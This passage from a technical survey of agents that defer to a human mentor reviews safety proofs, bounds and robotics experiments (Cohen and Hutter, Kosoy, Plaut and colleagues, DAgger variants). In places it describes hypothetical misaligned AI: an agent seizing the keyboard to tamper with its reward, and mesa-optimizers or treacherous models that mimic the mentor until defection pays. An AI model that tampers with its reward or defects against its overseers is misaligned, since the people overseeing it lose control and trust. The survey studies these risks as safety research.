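The designers don't have to describe E or even think of it. The set of world-models only has to include E's twin, which it does if E is simple enough to compute. It follows that if a program of limited complexity could identify the actions the mentor would never take, the probability that the agent never takes any of them approaches 1 as β approaches 1.

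The required β can be very close to 1. If c and w are both 0.001, a failure probability of 1 percent requires 1 − β to be 10⁻⁸. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, which would raise the weight of the true model. If that weight reached 0.5, 1 − β could be 5 × 10⁻⁶. But a β this close to 1 makes the agent consider many pessimistic models, like model 5 in the table, and it may defer on nearly every decision for a long time.

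The theorem also applies to beneficial new events, not only disasters. A pessimistic enough agent leaves both to the mentor, which may account for some of its capability cost.

Cohen and Hutter hope that pessimism would also discourage the agent from tampering with its own reward. If an operator types in the rewards, the agent's experience fits both a model in which reward is whatever number someone enters at the keyboard and one in which reward is the operator's satisfaction. An ordinary agent might seize the keyboard to find out which model is true. A pessimistic agent that considers both would give that plan a low value, because it fails under the second. They present this as a motivation for pessimism and don't claim to have proved it.

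### What a limit leaves open

A guarantee about the limit does not bound the loss along the way. An agent that earned 0.20 for its first billion decisions and 0.70 ever after would satisfy it. The theorem also compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the agent's current situation, so if the agent has driven into a ditch, the mentor takes over in the ditch. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection to a group of earlier guarantees that includes Cohen and Hutter's.

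*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a simple example of why a rate is hard to prove. In one environment, action a earns 1 every time, while a single use of action b leads to a state that earns 0 forever. In a second environment, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can't guarantee a good result, whatever algorithm it uses. Standard theory avoids such states, called traps, by assuming that there are none or that the agent regularly starts afresh. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed under these assumptions eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random.

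### Rates when the possibilities are few

Kosoy obtains a rate by assuming more about the mentor and the environment. The mentor never enters a trap in any state, and it takes the best action with at least some minimum probability. The agent starts with a finite list of N hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the mentor.

At the start of each block of steps, the agent draws one of its hypotheses at random, according to their current weights, and adopts the best policy under that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe, because the mentor never enters traps. If not, the agent defers to the mentor. The agent also deletes any hypothesis whose weight falls below a threshold, because one far-fetched hypothesis could otherwise make it defer indefinitely. This carries a small risk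 of deleting the true hypothesis.

Each deferral is informative because the remaining hypotheses make different predictions about what the mentor will do. The agent starts with limited uncertainty, so it needs to defer only a limited number of times.

Kosoy proves that the average loss per step shrinks as H^(−1/4), while the number of deferrals grows only as H^(1/4), where H = 1/(1 − γ) is again the effective length of a run. Making H 10,000 times larger divides the bound on loss by ten and multiplies the bound on deferrals by ten.

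This result compares the agent with the best policy, which is a more demanding standard than the mentor. Suppose the mentor in the three-action example repeats the behaviour policy and earns 0.60. None of the actions is a trap, and the mentor takes B 16 percent of the time, so Kosoy's agent would learn to earn nearly 0.70. Cohen and Hutter's theorem guarantees only 0.60 with the same mentor.

The bound also grows as N^(3/2). If we ignore the other constants, the bound on the loss with ten hypotheses doesn't fall to 0.1 until H reaches 10¹⁰. The designer must also fix the horizon in advance, because the block length and the deletion threshold depend on it.

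Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, obtain a rate without a finite list. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's world-models allow rewards as low as −L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying something new and much to lose. If it expects a steady 0.9 and L is 100, it will refuse a plan that could yield 1.0 forever if the plan has more than about a 0.1 percent chance of yielding −100 forever. The agent can maximise expected value without searching for the worst model.

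The agent hands control to a mentor whenever the best expected value falls to −1 or below. This agent doesn't explore by itself either, so a mentor also takes over at random, with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, for stretches that slowly lengthen. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent does nearly as well as its best mentor, or better, on all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps. They also prove that the agent's own policy never triggers a simple enough event before a mentor does. Like the 2020 results, these results compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the agent's current situation.

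With γ = 0.99, the mentors are still in charge about 70 percent of the time at step one million, because a random takeover lasts about 230 steps and follows about 100 steps of independent action. Their share falls to about 4 percent by step 10¹².

### When one mistake is enough

An average can hide a rare catastrophe, so *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) scores each step by the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The product of these scores is the probability of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run. An agent that scores 0.999 at every step has a high average but only a 37 percent chance of getting through 1,000 steps. To raise that chance to 99 percent, it needs a score of about 0.99999 per step.

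Regret here is the mentor's probability of getting through the run minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want total regret to go to zero as the run gets longer, which is much harder than making the average loss per step go to zero. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers and never sees the scores, because nobody observes the probability of an accident that didn't happen.

The agent can reuse a mentor's answer in another situation only if the two situations are related in some way. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization, which means that copying the action the mentor chose in another situation lowers the agent's payoff by at most a constant times the distance between the two situations.

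Even with this assumption, they prove that in general an agent must either keep asking or face near-certain catastrophe. Their construction splits the possible situations, the numbers from 0 to 1, into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and an answer about one section gives no information about the next. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions, and the constant is 1. The agent never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections, so it has to guess there and is wrong about half the time. It makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, each with an average 0.000025 chance of causing catastrophe. Its chance of surviving is well below 1 in 10,000, while the mentor is certain to survive.

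The construction works because the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues obtain a positive result when the agent knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's and is simple enough to learn. A finite VC dimension is sufficient if situations arrive with some randomness, so that no adversary can choose them exactly. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations on which policies in the class can produce every possible pattern of two actions. If an adversary can choose the situations exactly, the class needs a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure that limits how many mistakes an adversary can force.

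The algorithm keeps a weight on each candidate policy. At random times it asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weights of policies that predicted the answer wrongly, which keeps mistakes rare. Otherwise it draws a policy according to the weights and finds the nearest stored situation in which the mentor chose the action this policy recommends. It takes the action if that situation is close enough to the current one, and asks the mentor if it isn't. This distance check limits the harm from each mistake.

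If n dimensions describe a situation, the regret shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)), apart from a logarithm, and the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). The 2025 work by Plaut and colleagues extends the method to a wide range of underlying learning algorithms. The regret then shrinks slightly more slowly, as T^(−1/(2n+2)), but the number of questions also grows more slowly, as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The table gives the size of these terms for a run of a million steps, without constants or logarithms.

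| Dimensions | Regret, 2024 | Deferral rate, 2024 | Regret and deferral rate, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 3% |
| 10 | 52% | 72% | 53% |
| 100 | 93% | 97% | 93% |

These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates rather than predictions. With ten dimensions, the 2025 deferral rate would not reach 10 percent until the run was 10²² steps long. With the query penalty of 0.2 from the second section, a deferral rate of 53 percent would use up about 11 percent of the mentor's average reward.

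### Earning reward where mistakes are permanent

A useful agent has to earn reward as well as avoid catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues define regret as the mentor's total reward minus the agent's when both start from the same state and then act separately. If the mentor reaches a good state and the agent falls into a trap, the agent's regret grows at every later step, even if the mentor could do no better from inside the trap.

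They prove that both the total regret and the number of questions grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so the average loss per step and the deferral rate both go to zero. The proof splits the loss into loss from reaching worse states than the mentor and loss from choosing worse actions in the states reached. The first part is limited because an agent that avoids catastrophe under every admissible scoring must have close to the mentor's probability of being in any set of states. The second part is small because the agent rarely departs from the mentor's choices.

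That argument also explains why the agent has no systematic way to improve on its mentor. The algorithm ignores rewards and learns to predict what the mentor does. If the mentor always picked A, the agent would earn about 0.60, and its capability cost relative to the best policy would stay near 0.10 permanently.

| Agent | Reference policy | Loss | Deferrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Hutter | Mentor, from the agent's current situation | Zero or negative in the limit, no rate | Probability goes to zero, no rate |
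| Kosoy | Best policy | H^(−1/4) per step | H^(1/4) in total |
| Ebtekar and Cohen | Best mentor, from the agent's current situation | Small on all but about T^(2/3) steps | Random takeovers with probability t^(−1/3), plus any when expected value is low |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | Mentor, from the same start | T^(−1/(2n+2)) per step | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) in total |

### Do the assumptions hold?

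Cohen and Hutter can make it almost certain that their list of models contains the true environment by including every environment a computer could simulate. A designer who uses a shorter list loses that assurance. If every model on the list shares an error, the worst case over those models contains it too, just as an ensemble fails when all its networks make the same mistake. The safety proof also requires the twin of the true environment to be on the list. Kosoy's finite list and Plaut's known class of policies are even stronger assumptions.

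The mentor has to be safe in situations that the agent brings about, including some that the mentor would never have entered. A good driver may not drive well when taking over halfway through a skid, yet Kosoy's condition covers every state. In Cohen and Hutter's theorem, the mentor is allowed to cause E, and once E has happened, the theorem no longer limits what the agent may do. The catastrophe bounds are relative to the mentor, so if the mentor has a 37 percent chance of getting through the run, an agent with no regret does too. Plaut and colleagues therefore suggest that where no reliably safe mentor exists, it may be better not to build the application. But mentoring in these schemes is less demanding than supervising. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that the mentor only needs to know one safe action and doesn't have to recognise every dangerous one.

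Recognising similar situations may be the hardest requirement to meet in practice. Plaut's agents need to know the exact distance to the nearest stored situation, and that distance has to reflect risk. If a diagnosis changes abruptly when a spot on an X-ray exceeds 3 millimetres, a spot of 3.1 millimetres is not similar to one of 3, even though the images look almost identical. An agent that measures similarity badly will fail to ask its mentor for help when it should. Plaut and colleagues compare the requirement to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

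Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, describe an imitator that decides when to stop without using a distance measure. It follows one policy that fits the expert's demonstrations, checks it against a small set of other policies that fit them equally well, and stops at the first state where any of them would act differently. The number of checking policies it needs depends on the error it can tolerate, not on the length of the run or the size of the policy class. Suppose it draws 99 checking policies and the expert's policy comes from the same distribution. By symmetry, the chance that the expert's policy disagrees with the imitator's before any checking policy does is at most 1 percent. The expert's policy is not actually a random draw, but the paper uses a game-theoretic argument to derive a way of choosing checking policies that works for any expert in the class.

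For deterministic policies, both the stopping rate and the regret shrink roughly as the square root of log(number of policies)/(number of recorded runs). The guarantees weaken gradually if the expert's policy lies outside the class. But the method needs recordings of the states an expert passes through in the new environment. Its stopping rate is low only in the training environment, so it may stop almost at once in the new one. Goel and colleagues also count only the losses before the stop, which would be misleading for a car that stopped in fast traffic.

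Most of these agents require too much computation to run in their exact form. Cohen and Hutter give an approximate algorithm that looks ahead far enough to estimate values within a chosen error. For an error of 0.01 with γ = 0.99, it looks ahead 459 steps. With only two actions and two possible rewards, it would have to evaluate about 10²⁷⁶ futures for each world-model in the set. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent is incomputable when its prior covers every computable environment. Plaut's 2024 method avoids Bayesian inference but has to keep a weight for every policy in a list that approximates the whole class. For a one-dimensional problem with a VC dimension of 10 and a million steps, the bound on the list's size is about 10⁵⁶ policies.

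Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent an offline dataset at the start, so that it doesn't have to cover the whole space of situations by asking the mentor. They expect this could improve the bounds considerably, but they leave the analysis to future work.

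## An imitator that acts only where its plausible models agree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an agent that tries only to act as its mentor would, and defers to the mentor when its plausible models of the mentor disagree. It needs neither the rewards that Cohen and Hutter's agent plans with nor the measure of similarity between situations that Plaut's agents require.

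Most imitation learning theory, including DAgger's guarantee, assumes that each run starts afresh. Cohen and colleagues compare this to a driving agent that gets a new car after every crash. Their imitator has one unbroken run and no separate training phase, so it has to be careful from the first step.

### From disagreement to deferral

The imitator starts with a prior weight on each model in a countable list. Each model gives the probability that the mentor would take each action, given everything that has happened so far. At every step, the imitator does the following:

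1. It ranks the models by their current weight. It keeps each one whose weight is at least τ, the plausibility threshold, times the combined weight of that model and all heavier ones.
2. It finds the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives each action, and takes the action with that probability.
3. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the leftover probability, it defers to the mentor.
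4. If the mentor acts, it updates the weights in the same way as Cohen and Hutter's agent. Its own actions leave the weights unchanged.

Suppose the list contains three models of a mentor who faces actions A, B and C.

| Model | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

At τ = 0.1, the imitator ignores model 3 because its weight is below the required 0.10. The imitator picks A with probability 0.3, picks B with probability 0.2, and defers with probability 0.5. At τ = 0.05, it also keeps model 3, and the probabilities become 0.1 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.8 for deferring. If the mentor then picks A, model 3's weight falls below 0.02, so the imitator drops it and the probability of deferring returns to 0.5.

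Deferring changes how often each action occurs. If model 1 is right and τ = 0.1, the mentor acting alone would choose B 20 percent of the time. With the imitator in charge, B occurs 30 percent of the time, because the imitator chooses it 20 percent of the time and the mentor chooses it another 10 percent. B's probability has risen by a factor of 1.5, which is 1 plus the deferral probability of 0.5. As long as the true model is in the set, no action's probability can rise by more than this factor, and an action the mentor would never take keeps a probability of zero.

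### Guarantees for a run that never restarts

All the theorems assume that the mentor's true policy is on the list. Write w for its prior weight. Cohen and colleagues prove that

probability that the true model always stays in the set ≥ 1 − τ/w

This follows from the limit on bad luck described in the previous section. Losing the true model could be permanent, because if the remaining models agreed on everything, the imitator would stop asking the mentor, and without new answers the weights would never change. Designers should therefore set τ a few orders of magnitude below w. But they have to guess w, and Cohen and colleagues say they can offer no general guidance on it.

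Write θ for the probability of deferring at a given step. For a mentor with k possible actions,

expected sum of θ³ over all time ≤ (k/τ³) × (24/w + 12)

The sum is finite, so θ can't stay above any fixed level forever, but the total number of deferrals can still be infinite. For example, θ could fall as one over the square root of the number of steps, which would give about 2,000 deferrals in the first million steps and a total that keeps growing. The proof first bounds the squared disagreement between models on the mentor's observed choices. The third factor of θ appears because the imitator observes a choice only when it defers, which happens with probability θ.

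If S is the right-hand side, the expected number of deferrals in T steps is at most S^(1/3) × T^(2/3). This grows more slowly than the bounds Plaut and colleagues prove, which are T^(5/6) and T^(3/4) for situations with one dimension. But the constant can be large. Because τ has to be smaller than w, the prior weight of the truth, S grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴ as w shrinks, and halving both w and τ multiplies S by about 16. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence on w a weakness and don't know whether it can be improved.

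A similar bound applies to the gap between the imitator's action probabilities and the mentor's, so the imitator converges to the mentor if the true model stays in the set.

The main theorem bounds the probability that the imitator causes an event the mentor would be unlikely to cause. It requires that neither the environment nor the mentor reacts to whether the mentor or the imitator chose an action. This would fail if, for example, a client disliked dealing with machines and responded differently to them. Deferral can at most double the probability of any single action, so an event that depends on ten particular actions could become up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely. These factors can multiply over a long run, which makes the theorem's bound weak. If the mentor would cause an event with probability p, the bound shrinks towards zero as p does, but only about as fast as 1/(log(1/p))³.

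The theorem holds however bad the event is, whereas earlier theory assumed a bounded loss. Its guarantee is much stronger for events that the mentor would never cause. The imitator can cause such an event only if the true model has left the set, which happens with probability at most τ/w.

### A travel agency with fussy clients

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the imitator with a simulated travel agency employee who chooses restaurants for three clients. For each request, the employee makes four yes-or-no decisions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. The probability of a yes is fixed at 1/3, 2/3 or 1 for each client and feature. These twelve probabilities describe the employee completely, so there are 3¹², or 531,441, possible models. The 17 possible actions are the 16 combinations of answers and doing nothing.

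A client quits when the recommendations are more than 100 times as likely under some other set of probabilities as under the right one. A client who always wants a Michelin star quits after a single recommendation without one.

With τ = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked the employee an average of 486.75 ± 52.63 times in 32,768 steps, over 20 random seeds, and no client quit. It deferred on 1.5 percent of all steps, but on most steps no client makes a request and every model predicts that the employee will do nothing. Only about 12,300 steps need a real choice, and the imitator deferred on about 4 percent of those.

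The posterior at step 1,000 of one run shows how cautious this τ is. For one client and one combination of answers, the model with the most posterior weight gave a probability of 0.22, but the imitator used 0.11, which came from a model with about four million times less weight. The weights imply that the employee had already answered 44 requests from this client, and that the imitator would still have deferred on about 63 percent of further ones.

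A rough calculation explains the total. The imitator uses the employee's answers to tell a probability of 2/3 from one of 1/3. Each answer doubles or halves the odds, and on average two out of three move them toward the true value, for a net doubling about every three answers. Reaching odds of 10¹⁴ therefore takes about 140 answers per client, or 420 for all three. In this problem, making τ a hundred times smaller would add only about 20 questions per client.

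The theorem's guarantee is far weaker. With 17 actions and equal prior weights, it bounds the sum of θ³ only by about 2 × 10⁵⁰. In a run of 32,768 steps, that sum can't exceed 32,768 even if the imitator defers every time, so the bound doesn't restrict this run. It would guarantee a deferral rate below 1 percent only after about 2 × 10⁵⁶ steps. The tiny τ is much of the reason the bound is so large, but a τ that accepts a 1 percent risk of losing the true model still gives a bound of about 3 × 10³¹.

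Even a bound this loose shows that deferral eventually dies out for any mentor on the list and in any environment, even a changing one. But a designer can't use it to predict how many questions the imitator will ask, or whether it will become useful within a human lifetime. The experiment gives a usable number, but for an unusually easy case in which the mentor's habits never change, the list contains the true model, and each answer is evidence about exactly the probabilities that matter for the same client's next request.

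The safety guarantees differ just as widely in this example. The employee never sends a client who insists on a Michelin star to a restaurant without one, and the theorems limit the chance that the imitator ever does so to about 5 × 10⁻⁹. The employee could, though rarely, make an unlucky series of recommendations that causes another client to quit. For the imitator, the theorem guarantees a probability of this below 1 percent only if the employee's probability is below about 10 to the power −10²⁰.

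### The ceiling at the mentor's level

Like Plaut's agents, the imitator never uses rewards, so it cannot detect the mentor's mistakes. If the mentor followed the behaviour policy in the running example, the imitator's capability cost relative to the best policy would stay at 0.10 however long it ran. A perfect imitator of the previous section's coin-flipping mentor would keep flipping the coin, although Cohen and Hutter's reward-seeking agent can outperform that mentor.

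The benefit of this imitator is that it saves the mentor time. In the travel agency, it handled about 96 percent of the requests. With the query penalty of 0.2 used earlier, deferring on 1.5 percent of steps would reduce the reward by 0.3 percent of the mentor's average.

In a 2021 comment on Cohen's forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested that running many imitators together might raise the limit on their capability. He had in mind HCH, a scheme in which a simulated person answers hard questions by consulting further simulated copies. Christiano thought a faithful enough imitator could make this work with unlimited computing power, but he thought HCH itself would probably not be aligned with human interests.

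### How many questions would a real mentor face?

Inner alignment is the problem of ensuring that a trained system pursues the goal it was trained for. A system might contain a *mesa-optimizer*, a learned model with aims of its own, which predicts the mentor perfectly until a wrong prediction would serve those aims. Cohen's post proposes that the imitator ask for help when its plausible models disagree. A mesa-optimizer then can't act on its own as long as the true model is also among the plausible ones. Cohen doesn't claim in the post that this would be easy in practice.

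Christiano objected that the number of questions could be enormous even with a completely predictable mentor. Suppose the list contains N models, only one of which is right, and the imitator faces N decisions. On each decision, N − 1 models predict one action and the other model predicts a different one. The majority is right on every decision except one, where its action would be catastrophic and the other model is the true one. The imitator can't tell which decision that is, so it has to ask every time.

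The number of questions therefore grows as 1/w. Christiano thought w for a human mentor was probably below 2^(−10¹⁴). With a prior that halves for each extra bit of model length, that bound corresponds to a description of about 10¹⁴ bits, or 12.5 terabytes.

Cohen agreed that no method could do better in such a case, and said that his own bound was worse. But he considered it preposterous to expect the real world to work this way, with the wrong models failing one at a time. He expected an ordinary paragraph of text to be mispredicted by at least half of the models that start with more weight than the true one. Each observation would then eliminate a large share of them, and the number of questions would grow only with the logarithm of 1/w. Cohen and colleagues make a similar argument for letting the mentor act alone at first.

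The logarithm is also large. If each answer only doubled the true model's share, raising it from 2 to the power −10¹⁴ to one half would take about 10¹⁴ answers. A long, detailed answer would eliminate far more than half of the models, so Cohen's argument depends on how much evidence each answer contains.

Ordinary evidence also stops helping once the surviving models all predict ordinary behaviour well. Cohen argued that the outcome then depends on the weight of the true model relative to that of the treacherous ones, which behave well until it matters. He expected many of these to start misbehaving at the same moment, because some moments are better for treachery than others, and a single answer would then expose them together. Christiano had already called this ratio a possible fatal flaw, writing that the whole approach fails if treacherous models far outweigh the true one.

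Kosoy, whose delegative agent appeared in the previous section, responded with a different rule for when to ask. The rule assumes a deterministic mentor with two possible actions, a true model with a prior weight of at least w, and malign models with a combined prior weight of at most v. The imitator adds up the prior weights of the surviving models that predict each action. It acts if one total exceeds the other by more than v, or if no surviving model predicts the other action, and otherwise it asks. The malign models can't create a lead larger than v by themselves, so a larger lead must reflect what the harmless models predict.

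While the remaining weight is much more than v, the imitator asks a question only when the two totals are nearly equal, so each answer eliminates about half of that weight. After that, each answer removes at least one model with a weight of at least w. The number of questions is roughly log(1/v) + v/w. With v = 0.001 and w = 10⁻⁶, that is about 1,000, compared with a million for 1/w.

Christiano accepted this for deterministic mentors. For mentors who act partly at random, he expected about (v/w)² questions, which would be a million again in this example, because small shifts in probability can make a treacherous model hard to detect. Cohen was less sure that the result would carry over, since probabilities can shrink towards zero while their sum grows without limit. Later work by Goel and colleagues on a related problem confirms that random mentors are harder to imitate. They prove that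 an imitator may need on the order of 1/e³ demonstrations to keep both the stopping rate and the regret below a small error e, compared with 1/e² for a deterministic mentor. For an error of 1 percent, that is a million demonstrations instead of ten thousand, ignoring constants and the size of the policy class.

Nobody in the discussion could show that v/w is small. Christiano gave a significant probability to its being 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) or more. He was concerned about a malign model that simulates a whole universe whose inhabitants want to influence the imitator. Such a model must specify where in its universe the imitator's data come from. An attacker would choose a place where an attack is worthwhile, which shortens this part of the description and so raises the model's prior weight. Kosoy proposed a prior that gives every model a generous fixed allowance for this part, so that shortening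 it would not raise a malign model's weight. Christiano feared that an attacker could exploit any gap in such a prior. Kosoy thought that most flaws would affect the true and malign models alike, leaving v/w roughly unchanged.

Christiano also raised two practical problems. Efficient learning algorithms probably run one model most of the time, so comparing many models could multiply the computation required by v/w. Waiting for an answer may also be unsafe, since many well-behaved systems might stop at once.

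### When the true mentor is not on the list

A real person is unlikely to match any model on the imitator's list exactly. Suppose the mentor never picks C, but the only two models give C probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2. The imitator will then pick C at least a tenth of the time, without warning. More evidence can only shift weight between the two wrong models. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that assuming an exact match is often unrealistic. They think the imitator would plausibly still avoid a bad event if the best model on the list seldom causes it, but they don't prove this.

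Some later results show how much can depend on the assumption. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies a learner that can ask for the expert's estimate of an action's value. If the expert's policy belongs to the learner's class, a few questions can make the amount of data needed independent of a measure of the class's complexity. If it doesn't, the questions don't improve the general guarantee. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) likewise concludes that, without further structure in the environment, efficient learning can't be guaranteed when the expert is outside the class, even if the expert answers questions. Access to a mentor therefore can't always make up for a poor set of models. But both results concern the data needed for good performance, so they don't rule out an imitator that stays safe with an imperfect list.

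Results are more encouraging under extra assumptions. The agent of Plaut and colleagues needs only a list that approximates the mentor's possible policies, although the mentor's policy must still belong to the larger class that the list approximates.

Goel and colleagues drop even that requirement for deterministic policies. Their original method discards any policy that contradicts even one demonstration, which could eliminate every good approximation of an expert outside the class. The revised method penalises contradictions instead, and its guarantees weaken in proportion to how badly the class fits the expert. They measure this misfit by the probability that the best policy in the class departs from the expert at least once in a run, in either the old environment or the new one. This measure is demanding for long runs, because a policy with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of erring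 at each step departs from the expert at least once in 63 percent of 1,000-step runs.

Goel and colleagues also analyse an imitator that hands control to the expert instead of stopping, and count the losses over the whole run. This version accounts for the risk that the imitator leaves the expert in an unrecoverable situation, but its guarantee requires the expert's policy to be in the class.

Any practical version of Cohen and colleagues' imitator would probably have to work with an incomplete list of models. The travel agency's half a million models are manageable because each one breaks down into twelve independent probabilities, but a person's behaviour doesn't break down that way. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), which proposes using the imitator to restrain a reward-seeking language model, describes a practical approximation as an open question. A small ensemble of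 networks could stand in for the set of plausible models, but the paper expresses reluctance to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant kind of model that the data leave plausible.

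## How often deferring agents ask in experiments, and what it buys

Robotics researchers have been building practical deferring agents for about a decade, using small ensembles and other rough substitutes for a full set of plausible mentors. Most of these systems extend DAgger, in which the mentor labels every state the learner reaches. Later versions add a trigger, which is a rule for deciding at each step whether the agent or the mentor acts. The evidence for their safety comes more from experiments than from proofs, and the experiments also provide deferral rates.

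### What makes an agent hand over control

In SafeDAgger, from *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016), a second network predicts from the camera image whether the agent's steering will differ from the mentor's by more than a set amount. If so, the mentor drives. The network is trained on examples of the mentor's actions, but it doesn't need the mentor's input to make each prediction. Zhang and Cho tested SafeDAgger in a car-racing simulator with a rule-based controller as the mentor. An agent trained only by cloning drove badly alone on three new tracks. When the second network determined who drove, the same agent drove perfectly, and the mentor had control 7.11 percent of the time on empty roads and 10.81 percent in traffic. The mentor's share fell with further training, and after three more rounds the agent drove perfectly by itself.

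Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, objected that the same error may be harmless in open space and dangerous next to a wall. Their agent is an ensemble of networks trained on the mentor's demonstrations. It acts only if the networks' actions vary little and their average is close to the mentor's action. As *CubeDAgger* (2025) notes, this rule requires the mentor to supply an action at every step, so it doesn't save the mentor much work. The agent can instead defer based only on disagreement between the networks, and then it needs the mentor only when they disagree too much.

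On a simulated pendulum, the disagreement rule kept the agent close to states the mentor had labelled. The rule that compares actions also let the agent act in scattered, often dangerous states where its action happened to match the mentor's. But the disagreement rule treats familiar states as safe on the assumption that the mentor stays away from danger. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails when a task forces even a good mentor close to danger.

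An agent also needs a rule for taking control back. SafeDAgger uses the same prediction for both decisions, so control can pass back and forth every few steps. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, measure the mentor's burden as

burden = L × (number of switches) + (number of mentor actions)

where L is the time one switch takes, in units of one action. LazyDAgger asks under the same condition as SafeDAgger but returns control only when the agent's proposed action comes much closer to what the mentor is actually doing. In ten trials each of smoothing, aligning and folding a cloth with a physical robot, LazyDAgger succeeded eight times and SafeDAgger twice. Behaviour cloning never succeeded. LazyDAgger needed 21 switches and 43 human actions, against 53 switches and 34 human actions for SafeDAgger. By the usual measure LazyDAgger asked more, with a deferral rate of 48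 percent against 24 percent. But if each switch takes as long as five actions, its burden was 148 and SafeDAgger's was 299. In both of LazyDAgger's failures, the robot did not ask although its action would have differed greatly from the human's.

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) adds a measure of risk to the ensemble's measure of novelty. A learned Q-function estimates the discounted probability that the agent will complete the task from its current state, and the agent asks for help when that estimate is too low or the networks disagree too much. Training the Q-function requires a signal for success as well as demonstrations. The user sets how often the agent may ask, and the algorithm derives the thresholds from states the agent has already visited.

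The main test was a simulated task in which a robot arm picks up a ring and threads it over a peg. The table gives success rates after training, based on 100 runs by the robot alone and 20 with human help. The deferral rates come from the average number of human and robot actions in successful runs.

| Trigger | Success alone | Success with help | Handovers per run | Deferral rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
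| SafeDAgger | 24% | 85% | 4.0 | 20% |
| LazyDAgger | 48% | 55% | 1.7 | 12% |
| ThriftyDAgger, novelty only | 49% | 90% | 1.4 | 8% |
| ThriftyDAgger, risk only | 49% | 60% | 0.3 | 2% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73% | 100% | 1.4 | 20% |
| A person watches and decides | 57% | 100% | 1.2 | 14% |

With LazyDAgger, the human took 12 percent of the actions and made little difference to the result. With the novelty trigger, the human took 8 percent and helped far more. The timing of questions can therefore matter more than their number. The comparison is imperfect because each trigger also affected the agent's training, and 20 successes in 20 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 86 percent.

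The budget in this experiment was 1 percent, but the human performed 20 percent of the actions because the budget limits only how often the agent starts asking, and each handover lasted about 16 actions. Anyone who sets such a budget should check whether it limits the number of requests or the human's share of the actions.

Ten volunteers then each supervised three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. With ThriftyDAgger, they completed an average of 9.2 robot tasks and found 33.0 pairs of cards. The figures were 3.0 and 17.7 with SafeDAgger, and 5.1 and 20.9 with LazyDAgger. Volunteers who watched the robots constantly and chose when to step in completed 5.1 tasks, even though they had no card game to play. Volunteers using ThriftyDAgger performed 18 percent of all the actions, which took up about half of their time because they each had three robots.

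On a physical cable-routing task, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 runs alone and in all 15 with help, at a deferral rate of about 2 percent.

### A trigger that learns when the mentor would step in

The older methods have since become baselines. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) trains a network to predict when the mentor would intervene. In states where the mentor has acted, the network learns a score of −1 for the mentor's action and +1 for the agent's current action if the two differ too much. It also passes scores back to earlier steps, as Q-learning does with rewards, so the agent can ask before it makes a mistake. As the agent improves, fewer of its actions score high, so it asks less.

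They compared this method, called AIM, with the older ones in simulated driving and in a four-room grid world. Each method could use up to 2,000 steps of the mentor's time during training. The success rates are for the trained agent acting alone.

| Method | Driving: success | Driving: deferral rate in training | Grid: success | Grid: deferral rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 33% | – | 1% | – |
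| EnsembleDAgger | 60% | 55% | 38% | 36% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 58% | 21% | 42% | 27% |
| AIM | 82% | 24% | 63% | 9% |
| Mentor alone | 84% | – | 78% | – |

AIM's capability cost relative to the mentor is 2 percentage points in driving and 15 in the grid world. Deferral only improved training in these two tasks, whereas in the peg task it also rescued runs after training had ended. AIM's grid-world agent used only about 400 of its 2,000 mentor steps.

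The mentors in this study are neural networks, which favours AIM. In the opening runs, the mentor chooses when to intervene, stepping in whenever its action differs from the agent's by more than a threshold. AIM trains its trigger on the same rule. A person's reasons for intervening would be harder to learn.

### Thresholds that follow the mentor's answers

All these triggers need a threshold, and a badly chosen one can make an agent ask constantly or never. One way to set the threshold is conformal prediction, which uses a model's errors on past cases to build intervals that contain the right answer with a chosen frequency.

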